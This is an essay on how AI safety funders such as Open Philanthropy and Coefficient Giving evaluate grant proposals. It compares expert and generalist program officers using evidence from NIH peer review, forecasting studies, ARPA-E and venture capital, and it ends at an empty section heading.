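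If Y is equally likely to agree with X whether or not the agenda is promising, the likelihood ratio is 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. Suppose each adviser would call an agenda unpromising 70% of the time if it was and 30% of the time if it wasn't. A funder that starts out 50% confident that the agenda is unpromising should move to 70% after X calls it unpromising, and to about 84% if Y independently agrees. If Y merely repeats X's opinion, the funder should stay at 70%. Y may still add something after listening to X, as long as Y looks for flaws in X's reasons and would have disagreed if Y had found one.

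In the anonymised reviews of the self-reasoning paper, one adviser agreed with Christiano's published view that the problem probably wasn't serious, but added that they had considered it in significant detail themselves. Their agreement is therefore some additional evidence for his view, unless the anonymous adviser was Christiano. The outside academics were probably more independent of the advisers than the advisers were of each other. But Beckstead had asked them about the mathematics, not AI risk, so they couldn't confirm the judgment the grant mostly depended on.

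In 2017, the funder relied heavily on other people's assessments of expertise when it trusted a new reviewer partly because a close adviser and the machine learning community thought very highly of them. Goldman counts academic degrees and professional posts as such assessments, because they show that established experts were satisfied with someone's training. These credentials are a better guide when the work fits an established field. One professor who reviewed the inductive coherence paper found MIRI's researchers smart but thought they had "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares agreed that they approached the problems differently from most people in the field but said this was deliberate, and a funder can't judge from the professor's credentials whether it was a mistake.

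A novice can investigate an adviser's interests more easily. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. MIRI wanted the grant, so Open Philanthropy had reason to discount MIRI's view of its own work. Open Philanthropy has also disclosed that one applicant to a 2015 programme it supported was its paid scientific adviser and a friend of several staff. It avoided MIRI's older papers partly because Christiano might have worked on them. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect. Researchers who have built careers in machine learning may sincerely underrate an approach that would make their skills less relevant, and consulting more of them wouldn't reveal the bias.

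Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Hardly anyone today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see whether the astronomers were right. Someone who is repeatedly right deserves trust on the next question. A funder can't wait to see whether an alignment agenda prevents a catastrophe, but it can find out sooner whether a method worked on a larger model or whether other researchers took up an idea. Beckstead asked the applicant for numerical forecasts. A funder could also ask its advisers for them, record the results, and consult the better forecasters more often. This would test the advisers' knowledge of the field better than it would test their views on superintelligence.

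Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. He agrees that people use Goldman's kinds of evidence and are right to, but argues that using them well in a hard dispute itself takes expertise. A good debater can sound more convincing than a better scientist. Scientists also constantly rely on each other, and it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell sensible reliance from groupthink. Levy concludes that the evidence mainly helps people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so it works only for those who trusted the right people to begin with.

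That is a fair description of what happened in 2017, when Open Philanthropy extended its trust from a close adviser to someone the adviser admired. If the first adviser had been badly chosen, the recommendation could have made matters worse. But Levy's argument applies less to a program officer with some technical literacy, who can follow much of an argument, notice when a reviewer has misunderstood the proposal, and ask a second person about the exact point in dispute. Dewey did this kind of work on MIRI, and the review probably needed him or someone like him. Outside advice can save a funder from hiring a specialist in every subfield, but it probably can't replace technical literacy on the staff.

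### Panels

A panel spares an officer from weighing each reviewer's opinion alone and lets a funder compare many proposals at once. The first large example in AI safety was the 2015 programme of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit then run by volunteers. Elon Musk had given the institute $10 million for research to keep AI beneficial, and it planned to award about $6 million in a first round.

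AI experts reviewed first-round applications from nearly 300 applicants, the institute invited some applicants to submit full proposals, and a review panel met in late June to decide the final allocations. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the funder sent representatives to that meeting and then added $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the panel had judged strongest. The 37 funded projects included work on how AI systems could learn what people want, a system for explaining an AI's decisions, studies of autonomous weapons and economic effects, and an Oxford-Cambridge policy centre.

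Open Philanthropy was pleased with the panel's decisions but hadn't relied on it alone. Its program officer Howie Lempel had read the first-round applications with help from Amodei. The institute had polled its reviewers and given Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many proposals were good. Lempel and his colleagues thought the proposals were strong overall, but that significantly fewer were very strong than the estimate had implied. The institute was asking for money at the time, so it had a reason to present the applications favourably, and Open Philanthropy could not have noticed the difference without its own readers.

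The panel could also judge only the proposals it received. After hearing from the first-round reviewers, the institute told finalists that they had a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets contributed to this and to the fairly small amount of deep learning among the funded projects, an unlucky gap given how AI later developed. For future competitions, it resolved to ask people from the field to comment on the application process before applicants saw it. This supports Jake Mendel's point that technical knowledge matters before anyone submits a proposal.

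The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, supported university research on the safety of machine learning systems. At the foundation, panels of outside researchers rate proposals, but their role is advisory. A program officer on the foundation's staff reads their reviews and recommends which proposals to fund. The officer can therefore recommend a proposal the panel disagreed about, but needs to understand the subject well enough to explain why.

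The UK Alignment Project gives its expert reviewers and moderation board a larger role in the final decision. But they see only the proposals that staff have shortlisted, and in the first round staff rejected far more applications than the experts did. An unusual proposal that staff failed to understand would never have reached the experts. Sending every application to outside reviewers would have reduced that risk, but it would have taken a lot of researchers' time, and the funder would still have had to decide how much to trust the reviewers' scores.

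## How well experts and non-experts judge research

People who want researchers as program officers usually assume that research experience makes someone a more accurate judge of proposals. Accuracy could mean three things here. An officer reading the invented proposal for a probe that detects deception might spot a flaw in the method, such as a missing control. The officer might also predict a result, such as whether the probe will beat simply asking the model if it is lying. And the officer has to judge whether a working probe would make a catastrophe less likely. Someone who is good at spotting flaws may be no better than average at the other two.

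The evidence comes mostly from medicine and social science, with a few recent experiments on AI research. None of the studies below tested program officers at AI safety funders. Most compared experts with other experts, so the studies can show how good expert judgment is but seldom how much worse a generalist would do.

### Spotting a flawed method

Experts seem to be best at telling sound applications from seriously flawed ones. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) report general agreement that reviewers can do this, but they doubt that reviewers can do much else.

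It is less clear that the best-qualified experts are needed. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* measured how often two reviewers agreed on whether an application scored well enough to fund. They agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones, and pairs with more expertise agreed about as often as pairs with less. Part of the gap between poorer and top applications comes from the scoring scale, because the unfundable scores covered a much wider range than the fundable ones. Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong. The less expert reviewers were still reviewers, so they may have known far more than a generalist would.

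Experts also miss a lot when they judge a plan before anyone has tried it. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 written by human researchers and 24 by an AI system. Expert reviewers had rated the ideas in an earlier study. The team then recruited 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper on it. A group of 58 expert reviewers judged the papers and code without knowing whether a human or the AI had produced each idea.

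Reviewers who saw only the ideas rarely discussed the details of the experiments. Reviewers who saw the finished work complained about missing comparisons with earlier methods, high computing costs and methods that wouldn't generalise. The first group had overlooked almost all of these problems. A researcher carrying out one AI-written idea had to drop an experiment because the dataset it required didn't exist, which any program officer could have discovered by searching for the dataset.

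Some of the faults may have come from the people who carried out the plans, since they made about three changes to each one. In six cases they replaced a planned evaluation by human judges with an automatic one, and a reviewer of one of these papers criticised the lack of human evaluation. Still, the first reviewers were mostly researchers in the field, and they often assumed in their comments that the method would work. An officer with a list of standard questions about controls and baselines might catch more faults than an expert who reads quickly for an interesting idea. Finding subtler faults takes the right specialist, like the reviewer who found the problems in one of MIRI's proofs.

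### Choosing among good proposals

After removing the flawed proposals, a funder still has to choose among the rest. Most of the evidence on this comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. Panels of scientists score each application on its significance, approach, innovation, investigator and research environment. The NIH then turns the scores into percentiles, where 0 is best, and funds applications roughly in that order.

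Two economists compared these percentiles with the later output of 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among applicants with similar records and institutions, a score about ten points worse was associated with roughly 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, and 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%. Reviewers had therefore learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV, and were especially good at recognising work that would become very influential.

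Fang and colleagues re-analysed the 102,740 grants in this data with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the score accounted for only about 1% of the variation in citations. In a random pair with one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations. They suggested that reviewers could just identify the top fifth of applications, and the NIH could then choose among these by lottery or according to its priorities.

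The two analyses are compatible. In the re-analysis, a score ten points worse was still associated with about 96 fewer citations on average, but citation counts for individual grants varied by hundreds. The panels' judgment was therefore somewhat informative across tens of thousands of grants but a poor guide to any single one. An AI safety funder makes far fewer grants than the NIH, so luck could easily hide a real difference in judgment between two of its officers.

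Neither analysis could show what became of rejected proposals, and citations are a rough measure of scientific value. Scientists gave all the scores, so the analyses also can't show how well a panel of generalists would have judged the proposals.

About 1% of the funded grants in the economists' study had scores worse than 50, so the NIH must have made an exception for them. Among these grants, those with worse scores had more citations. The economists inferred that program officers had made these exceptions for projects that were better than their scores suggested. This is encouraging for a funder that lets its officers overrule reviewers. However, the NIH also makes exceptions after appeals and gives special consideration to new investigators, so the officers' scientific judgment may not fully explain the result. The figures also don't show whether officers with more research experience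 chose better.

Reviewers' scores may predict so little partly because reviewers disagree with each other. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement in either the scores or the written comments, and the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. One of the investigators explained in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

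All 25 applications were fairly good, though. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH had funded some at once and the others after revision. The reviewers might have agreed more if the set had included bad applications. That explanation is less convincing because agreement was also low in a separate experiment with 412 scientists, where the NIH had turned down half of the 48 proposals.

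Discussion can make a panel look more reliable than it is. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them. Reviewers had persuaded others on their own panel, but different panels had reached different conclusions, so a funder that hears a unanimous answer from one panel can't assume another would agree.

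Reviewers at some other funders agree more. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites average agreement of 0.18 to 0.37 across nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among reviewers of applications to a European Union research programme. Its authors think this may be partly because the applications were of high quality, which is surprising, since reviewers elsewhere disagree most about the best applications. Low agreement therefore isn't inevitable, but nobody seems to have a simple way to avoid it.

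More expertise doesn't appear to make reviewers agree much more. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It tested whether agreement depended on factors including reviewers' expertise, experience and similarity to each other, and found mostly small effects. A funder probably shouldn't expect two interpretability researchers to reach the same verdict just because both know the subject. Their disagreement can still be useful if each has noticed something the other missed.

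### Predicting a result

Studies of prediction can check judgments against what happened, and a few have tested people without much expertise. The best-known example comes from psychology, where several large projects have repeated famous experiments and many of the original results didn't hold up. *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020) tested whether 233 people without a doctorate in psychology could guess, from short descriptions of 27 findings, which ones other scientists had reproduced. People who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time, compared with 67% for people who were also told how strong the original evidence was.

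In an experiment summarized in a preprint by Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2019), laypeople judged whether 27 findings had held up. About half had, so giving the same answer every time would have scored around 52%. The laypeople did modestly better than that overall, and much better when nearly all of them agreed. Nine of the ten findings they most trusted had held up, and none of the four they most distrusted had. They were divided on the other 13.

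This helps the case for generalists, with two reservations. The findings concerned everyday behaviour, such as whether comparing yourself with a respected person makes you feel worse. Most people have some experience of that, which nobody has of a model's internal activations. The researchers had also rewritten the descriptions in plain language. Applicants write their own proposals, so someone would have to do the same for a generalist officer. But the improvement from 59% to 67% suggests that a non-expert can use a technical assessment if someone, such as an outside adviser, explains it clearly.

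The experiment had no expert group for comparison. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) compared experts with one another by asking academics to forecast the outcomes of 15 versions of an experiment. None of their measures of expertise was associated with better forecasts, and full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. The average of five experts' forecasts was much more accurate than a single expert's forecast. Other economists have reported large and persistent gaps between academics' and laypeople's predictions in many settings. Differences in expertise among academics may therefore matter little, even where academics as a group have an advantage over the public.

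Professionals can also predict less accurately than very crude rules. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) drew partly on an experiment that tested 53 ways of encouraging gym members to exercise more. The experiment's researchers had asked 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies to predict how well each would work. The paper compared these predictions with a rule that assumed no method would have any effect. A program officer with no research experience could apply the same scepticism to new alignment methods, but applying it strictly would mean funding none of them.

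#### Predicting results in AI research

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well experts could predict the results of AI research. They showed the experts pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways of making a model ignore its safety training, without the results. The experts had to say which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

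In the human test, 25 researchers judged 45 pairs in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text. Five researchers judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it. Two-thirds of them had published on the topic they were judging. The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is about what guessing would give. A language model that the team trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave access to older papers was right on 29, or 64.4%.

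The test was small enough that even if the experts' votes were really right 60% of the time, they would still score 22 or lower a little under one time in ten. The team also described these pairs as challenging, and the trained model reached 77% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs. The experts may do better on ordinary pairs, and they would surely do better with a day to read the literature. Accuracy rose to 60% when the team counted only the expert who had performed best on each topic, but a funder has to choose its advisers before it knows who will be right.

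The test included no generalists, but they could hardly have done much worse than the experts unless something about the ideas systematically misled them. Complicated mathematics might have, as it often misled the experts too. The result also shows that averaging five opinions, which worked well for DellaVigna and Pope, doesn't help when most of the experts are wrong in the same direction.

The reviewers in the project by Si and colleagues did something closer to a funder's work, because they judged ideas that nobody had tried yet. If they had been good at judging such ideas, the ones they rated highly would also have scored highly after the work was finished. The table gives the correlation between the scores before and after the work, where 1 means the earlier scores predicted the later ones perfectly and 0 means they didn't predict them at all.

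| Score | Ideas written by people (19) | Ideas written by AI (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Novelty | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Overall | 0.16 | −0.09 |

These results are poor, even allowing for the small sample. With 19 ideas, a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to nearly 0.6. The later scores also came from human reviewers, and if those reviewers disagreed as much as reviewers usually do, that alone would keep the correlation low.

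As a group, the reviewers also overestimated the AI-written ideas. Before the experiments, they rated the expected effectiveness of these ideas at an average of 6.0 out of 10, against 4.8 for the human ideas. Afterwards the AI ideas averaged 4.1, while the human ideas stayed at 4.8. Applicants can now use language models to write persuasive proposals, so an officer with research experience shouldn't assume that a plan is good because it sounds like good research.

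Grantmakers have several advantages over the experts in both experiments. They can question applicants, call former colleagues and look at preliminary results. The experts also didn't know who would carry out the ideas they judged, which funders usually consider very important. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well officers judge whole grants, but they make it hard to claim that someone who has published in a field can usually tell from a written plan which experiment will work. Open Philanthropy, the largest AI safety funder, helped pay for both projects.

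### Judging whether a result would matter for safety

Researchers have hardly tested how well people judge whether a proposal will reduce risk. A project can use sound methods and produce the result it promised without reducing any risk. Wen and colleagues scored ideas by their performance on benchmarks, but a method can beat others on a benchmark that no AI company cares about. The NIH studies counted citations, which show that other scientists found a paper useful or at least worth mentioning. A paper on probes could be cited thousands of times even if no company used probes to monitor its models.

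The excitement score used by Si and colleagues comes a little closer, because the reviewers of the finished papers had to consider whether the work would change its field. But a paper can influence natural language processing without making advanced AI safer. Only six of the 43 ideas were about safety, including ways to defend a model against malicious prompts and to make it behave as if it had forgotten something. Nobody asked whether such a defence would matter in a system that was itself trying to deceive its developers.

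It is unclear who the experts on a project's importance would be. Someone who has trained many probes will know how they fail, but an officer who has worked in policy may know more about whether an AI company would act on a probe's alarm. Empirical and conceptual researchers also disagree about what matters, so research experience may improve judgments of importance only for people whose general view of AI risk is right.

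As with outside advisers, a funder could record its officers' forecasts, such as whether a company will adopt a method within two years. After fifty grants, it could roughly compare its researchers with its generalists. The comparison would be fair only if both groups had made forecasts about the same proposals, so the funder would have to ask some officers for forecasts about grants they weren't handling.

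### Language models as readers of proposals

If generalists lack technical judgment, they might get some of it from a language model. Some research funders have begun to use or test models as readers, partly because human reviewers are hard to find. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) quotes a private estimate that reviewers decline nine out of ten requests from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's national research funder.

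The Spanish foundation La Caixa already uses a model to sort applications. According to the same paper, the model scores every proposal, and two experts quickly review the ones with the lowest scores. La Caixa rejects a proposal at this stage only if both experts agree that it is weak. All other proposals get three detailed expert reviews, so screening out weak ones early can save experts' time.

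UKRI is being more cautious. In September 2026, it announced a trial that will compare a model's verdicts on past applications with the decisions people made. UKRI will also test whether its staff can screen applications and reject some without outside review. The staff trial may be more useful for AI safety funders, because it could show how often non-specialists reject applications that specialists would have funded.

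The Estonian Research Council plans a test as well. In ERR News' *Prorector*, Mari Moora, the vice rector for research at the University of Tartu, objects that human experts answer for their assessments and risk their reputations, while it is hard to know what a model's verdict depends on. She also worries that applicants will start writing for the model and that unconventional ideas may not be judged fairly. In ERR's *Prorektor*, the head of the council says that nothing has been decided yet.

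These models are hard to evaluate because many tests compare their scores with those of human experts. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a correlation of only 0.2 between reviewers' scores for 4,000 social science proposals. A model whose scores had a 0.2 correlation with one reviewer's would be as good a substitute for that reviewer as a second reviewer, but both might be wrong about the research. UKRI's trial will have the same weakness unless it also measures how the funded projects turn out.

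Models probably help most with spotting flawed methods. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews of papers overemphasize technical validity and underemphasize novelty, compared with expert reviews. This imbalance could be useful to a generalist. An officer who has already spoken to the applicants' referees could ask a model which controls are missing, then raise the answers with the applicants. But the officer still has to know which objections are serious. Someone with technical literacy can often work that out by asking follow-up questions, whereas someone without it may believe whichever answer sounds most confident.

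In 2025, Wen and colleagues found that ordinary language models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing at predicting which research ideas would succeed, even with access to older papers. Only their specially trained model did well, and it was right on 21 of 33 unpublished ideas. Much stronger models have appeared since, so an ordinary one may now do better than o3 did. Training still seems to help, as *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small trained models matched or beat leading general ones at picking the better of two ideas. That study covered only natural language processing, and it didn't show how much such a model would help someone draw up a shortlist.

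These forecasters learn from thousands of earlier experiments with clear winners. A funder could use one to compare two methods for resisting malicious prompts, but no such set of experiments exists for theories about how an AI system could trust its successor. The model that Wen and colleagues trained also can't explain its choices. Officers at Coefficient Giving have to argue for their grants, and a model's prediction alone would be a weak case to bring to a manager.

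A model can set out arguments for and against the importance of a piece of research, and a good one may raise a consideration the officer had missed. None of these tests shows that it can identify which argument is right. A generalist who relied on a model to judge importance would face much the same problem as with two advisers who disagree, and would also have no career or track record to check.

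An AI safety funder could measure how much a language model helps its staff with technical review. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) planted faults in real grant proposals to test whether language models would find them. The funder could plant faults in old proposals, with the applicants' consent, and give copies to a researcher, a generalist and a generalist with a model. If the generalist with the model found nearly as many faults as the researcher, the funder would have less reason to require research experience for that part of the job.

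## How a program officer's background affects what gets funded

Two officers who judge proposals equally well could still fund different things, because they would look for projects in different places and find different ones easy to defend. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Jake Mendel told possible job applicants that the funder's strategy for technical grants was underdeveloped. He said that a new hire who wanted to prioritise a neglected kind of work would have a good chance of making a lot of it happen. A funder that hires a technical officer is therefore partly choosing which research areas will grow.

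Most of the evidence on how large this effect is comes from medical research, energy research and venture capital.

### Reviewers who know a field and favour it

NIH committees often include members who know an applicant's work well. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that these members were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

In an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), she explained how she separated the two effects. She used records of almost 100,000 applications, and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Because reviewers tend to cite good scientists, close applicants might win more often on merit alone. To account for this, she used the makeup of NIH committees, which each have 15 to 30 "permanent" members, who serve four-year terms,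 and 10 to 20 temporary ones, who come when staff need them. The two groups have similar scientific records, but the permanent members have more influence.

Suppose two applicants are considered at the same meeting, and each has been cited by two of the reviewers there. The first applicant was cited by permanent reviewers and the second by temporary ones, who have less influence. If such applicants are equally good on average, any advantage for the first must come from the greater influence of the reviewers close to their work.

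Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. The NIH expects so much preliminary evidence that many applicants have nearly finished the research when they apply, and they often publish it even if they don't get the grant. She matched the titles of applications with the titles and abstracts of the applicants' later papers, and counted citations only to papers that came out too soon for the grant to have affected them.

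With a measure of quality, she could distinguish knowledge from favouritism. A reviewer who knows more about an area helps its strong applicants and hurts its weak ones, whereas a reviewer who favours it helps both. The table illustrates the difference with made-up chances of winning a grant.

| Committee | Strong application | Weak application |
|---|---|---|
| No close reviewer | 30% | 10% |
| Close reviewer who only knows more | 40% | 5% |
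| Close reviewer who only favours the area | 35% | 15% |
| Close reviewer who does both | 45% | 10% |

Li found both effects. Each additional permanent member close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would. The committees were also better at recognising good work by applicants close to a permanent member. The correlation she used to measure this was over 50% higher for those applicants.

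The benefit of the committees' knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their favouritism. In the draft, Li estimated that if the committees had treated close applicants like any others, the quality of the research they funded would have fallen by 2–3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the published estimate at around 3%.

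A program officer has far more influence than one member of an NIH committee of 25 to 50. At Coefficient Giving, the officer who investigates a typical grant needs the active approval of only one other person. The officer's knowledge and bias should therefore both have larger effects there, and it isn't obvious that the knowledge would still outweigh the bias. An NIH committee also includes people from neighbouring areas who can object when a colleague praises a weak application, while a small team may have nobody who can do this.

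Li's draft also models when to follow a biased reviewer. A committee can fund an application or use the money for something else worth *U*. The reviewer gets a benefit *B* whenever work in their own area is funded, so they recommend any such application they expect to be worth more than *U* − *B*. If *U* is 5 and *B* is 1, they recommend everything they expect to be worth more than 4. The committee knows this, but should still follow the recommendation as long as the applications above 4 are worth more than 5 on average. If *B* is so large that the average drops below 5, the recommendation is useless and the committee should spend the money elsewhere.

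A manager who approves a specialist's grants has to decide whether to rely on the specialist's recommendations. An interpretability specialist's advice is still useful if they are somewhat too keen on interpretability, but not if they would recommend nearly any project in the area, however much they know.

### Experts who mark their own field down

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found what looks like the opposite in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They redesigned a real competition at an American medical school for research ideas on endocrine (hormone-related) diseases. The school received 150 single-author proposals of about six pages each. The team recruited 142 researchers from the school's faculty and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. The reviewers didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring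 it.

The evaluators were all eminent and averaged about 100 publications, but only about a third had published on these diseases. A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team measured how closely its keywords matched those on each evaluator's papers.

Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones on a ten-point scale, where scores typically varied by 2.6 points. The researchers think that experts see more in a proposal, and that outsiders mostly miss faults, such as a measurement that won't work, because a proposal's promise is usually plain to everyone.

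The team did not find that evaluators were especially hard on the proposals closest to their own work, or on close proposals that were also highly original. If evaluators had instead been marking down their competitors, at least one of these patterns should have appeared.

The choice of evaluators changed the ranking a lot. When the team ranked the proposals using only the closest experts' scores, the average proposal moved about 32 places out of 150. The experts also seemed better at separating the best proposals from the merely good ones, but the team inferred this from patterns in the scores, since nobody knew how good the proposals were.

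Li's results and these can both hold. As Boudreau and colleagues mention, NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and argued about them in a meeting, whereas the medical school's evaluators read anonymous proposals alone. The studies also measured closeness differently. Li's close reviewers had already used the applicant's work, while the medical school's had only worked on similar subjects. A scientist might be hard on a stranger's proposal because its faults are obvious, but still argue in committee for someone whose papers they have relied on for years.

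Program officers work more like the NIH reviewers. They know who the applicants are, talk to them for weeks or months, and defend their favourites to colleagues, so favouritism is probably the greater danger. Harshness could still matter if a team compares scores across areas. A specialist might give a 6 out of 10 to a good interpretability proposal while a generalist gives a 7 to an equally good proposal on evaluations. The area with the better judge would then lose money.

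Mendel's colleague reports the reverse, that the team made more interpretability and theory grants because it had a specialist. The difference may be partly because a program officer who notices a fault can ask the applicant to fix it, while the medical school's evaluators could only take points off.

#### Very novel proposals

Closeness made no difference to how the medical school's evaluators treated novelty. The team measured each proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised a proposal's scores, but the most novel fifth scored clearly lower. A straight line fitted to all the scores falls by about 2.7 points on a ten-point scale from the least to the most novel proposal.

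The evaluators could have been right, as very original ideas may fail more often. The team couldn't vary the originality of a single proposal, so it could only compare different proposals. But the evaluators disagreed no more about very original proposals than about ordinary ones. They might have disagreed more if they had recognised the original ones as long shots with a chance of great success.

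AI safety funders have reason to worry about this result. Many conceptual researchers think the field still lacks the right ideas, and a proposal for a new idea would combine subjects that few people have combined before. Averaging scores from more reviewers wouldn't help, because all the reviewers would tend to mark the proposal down.

### Officers who overrule the reviewers

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, lets its program directors ignore reviewers' scores. It hires technical experts for three-year terms, and each designs a program around a goal such as cheaper car batteries. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the law gives directors significant discretion in recommending projects. The head of the agency makes the final decision but nearly always follows their recommendations.

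Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, compared the directors' choices with those that review scores alone would have produced. They had 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three outside reviews each. For example, the battery programme funded nine of its 74 proposals, so they checked whether each winner was among the nine with the highest average scores.

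Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% would not have been selected under that test. If the directors had ignored scores, the figure would have been closer to 69%, so the reviews had some influence on their choices. An extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points.

Directors were more likely to choose a proposal if one reviewer was very enthusiastic about it, and a single very negative review did little harm. Between two proposals with the same average score, they tended to choose the one that reviewers disagreed about. They were also more likely to choose a proposal that a reviewer had called "creative", but this may be partly luck, because the study tested 15 words and only that one predicted selection after accounting for the average score.

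Interviews with nine current and former staff suggest other reasons for departing from the scores:

- Directors wanted several different approaches to the same problem. The battery programme funded new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium. A reviewer who had read only a few proposals couldn't know which approach was missing.
- Some directors discounted reviewers who were far from their own subject or who always gave low scores. A director who does this is correcting, informally, for the kind of harshness that Boudreau and colleagues measured.
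- Directors had different tastes. Some wanted a mixture of safe and risky projects in each programme, while others wanted high risk throughout.

The projects that directors funded despite low scores did about as well as the others in the short term. Goldstein and Kearney compared publications, patent applications and commercial progress, such as raising private money or forming a company, and found no significant difference in 13 of 15 comparisons. In the other two, projects with a low score from at least one reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application.

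With only 165 projects, the study could easily have missed a real difference. When rescued projects are identified by average score, they were three percentage points more likely to make commercial progress, but the margin of error runs from about 14 points less likely to 20 points more likely. The study also couldn't show what the high-scoring projects that directors rejected would have achieved, and it ended too early to show whether any project had transformed the energy system. Kearney is an investor at a firm that supports some companies ARPA-E has funded.

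This is good evidence that individual officers with real freedom choose very different projects from those a panel's scores would select. It is less clear that their backgrounds explain the difference. ARPA-E's directors often have similar careers to the reviewers they overrule. Unlike the reviewers, they designed the programme, saw every proposal and took a job with a mission to fund risky ideas. Their three-year terms may also matter, since a director who will soon leave has no career reason to build a record of safe choices.

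All the directors were technical experts, so the study can't show what generalists would have done with the same freedom. Generalists could have wanted a varied set of projects and noticed when a reviewer was enthusiastic, but they would have had more trouble deciding which enthusiastic reviewer to believe.

### Specialist and generalist investors

Research on venture capital compares specialists with generalists more directly. *Specialization and Success* (Gompers, Kovner and Lerner, 2009) found a strong positive relationship between how specialised a firm's individual investors were and how successful the firm was. In that study, generalists seemed to do worse both because they divided money badly between industries and because they chose worse companies within each.

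The first reason is a problem for Holden Karnofsky's argument that a funder should look across many fields for outstanding opportunities, because people who look widely should at least be good at noticing which field deserves more money. Perhaps they notice too late, or can't tell a real opportunity from a fashion. A related study by Gompers, Kovner and colleagues found that when public markets signalled better prospects in an industry, firms with a lot of experience there increased their investments more than firms with little experience, or with experience elsewhere. The extra investments didn't do significantly worse.

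Narrowing a firm's overall focus mattered much less when its individual investors were highly specialised. An AI safety funder could therefore cover many kinds of work without losing much, as long as each officer concentrated on a few.

Like investors, grantmakers look for capable founders, judge untried plans, and depend on a few large successes. An officer who helps launch an organisation and then advises its leaders does much the same work as an early investor.

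But investors eventually learn how much money they made, so a specialist can improve with practice, and firms can drop people who keep losing money. An AI safety officer may never learn whether a grant reduced the risk of a catastrophe. Founders also choose their investors, partly for their contacts and advice, so some of a specialist's success may come from being offered better companies. Officers have less of this advantage, because grantees don't have to give up a share of their organisation and can usually accept money from several funders. Success might also lead firms to specialise, because they can afford to hire more people.

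The word "specialist" also means something different here, since an investor can specialise in biotechnology for twenty years without having run an experiment. By that standard, a governance officer who has spent five years on AI policy is a specialist, and an interpretability researcher who handles proposals in 21 areas is close to a generalist. The results support letting officers stay in one area long enough to know it well, but they offer much less support for requiring those officers to have been researchers.

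### Comparing Coefficient Giving's grants before and after Mendel

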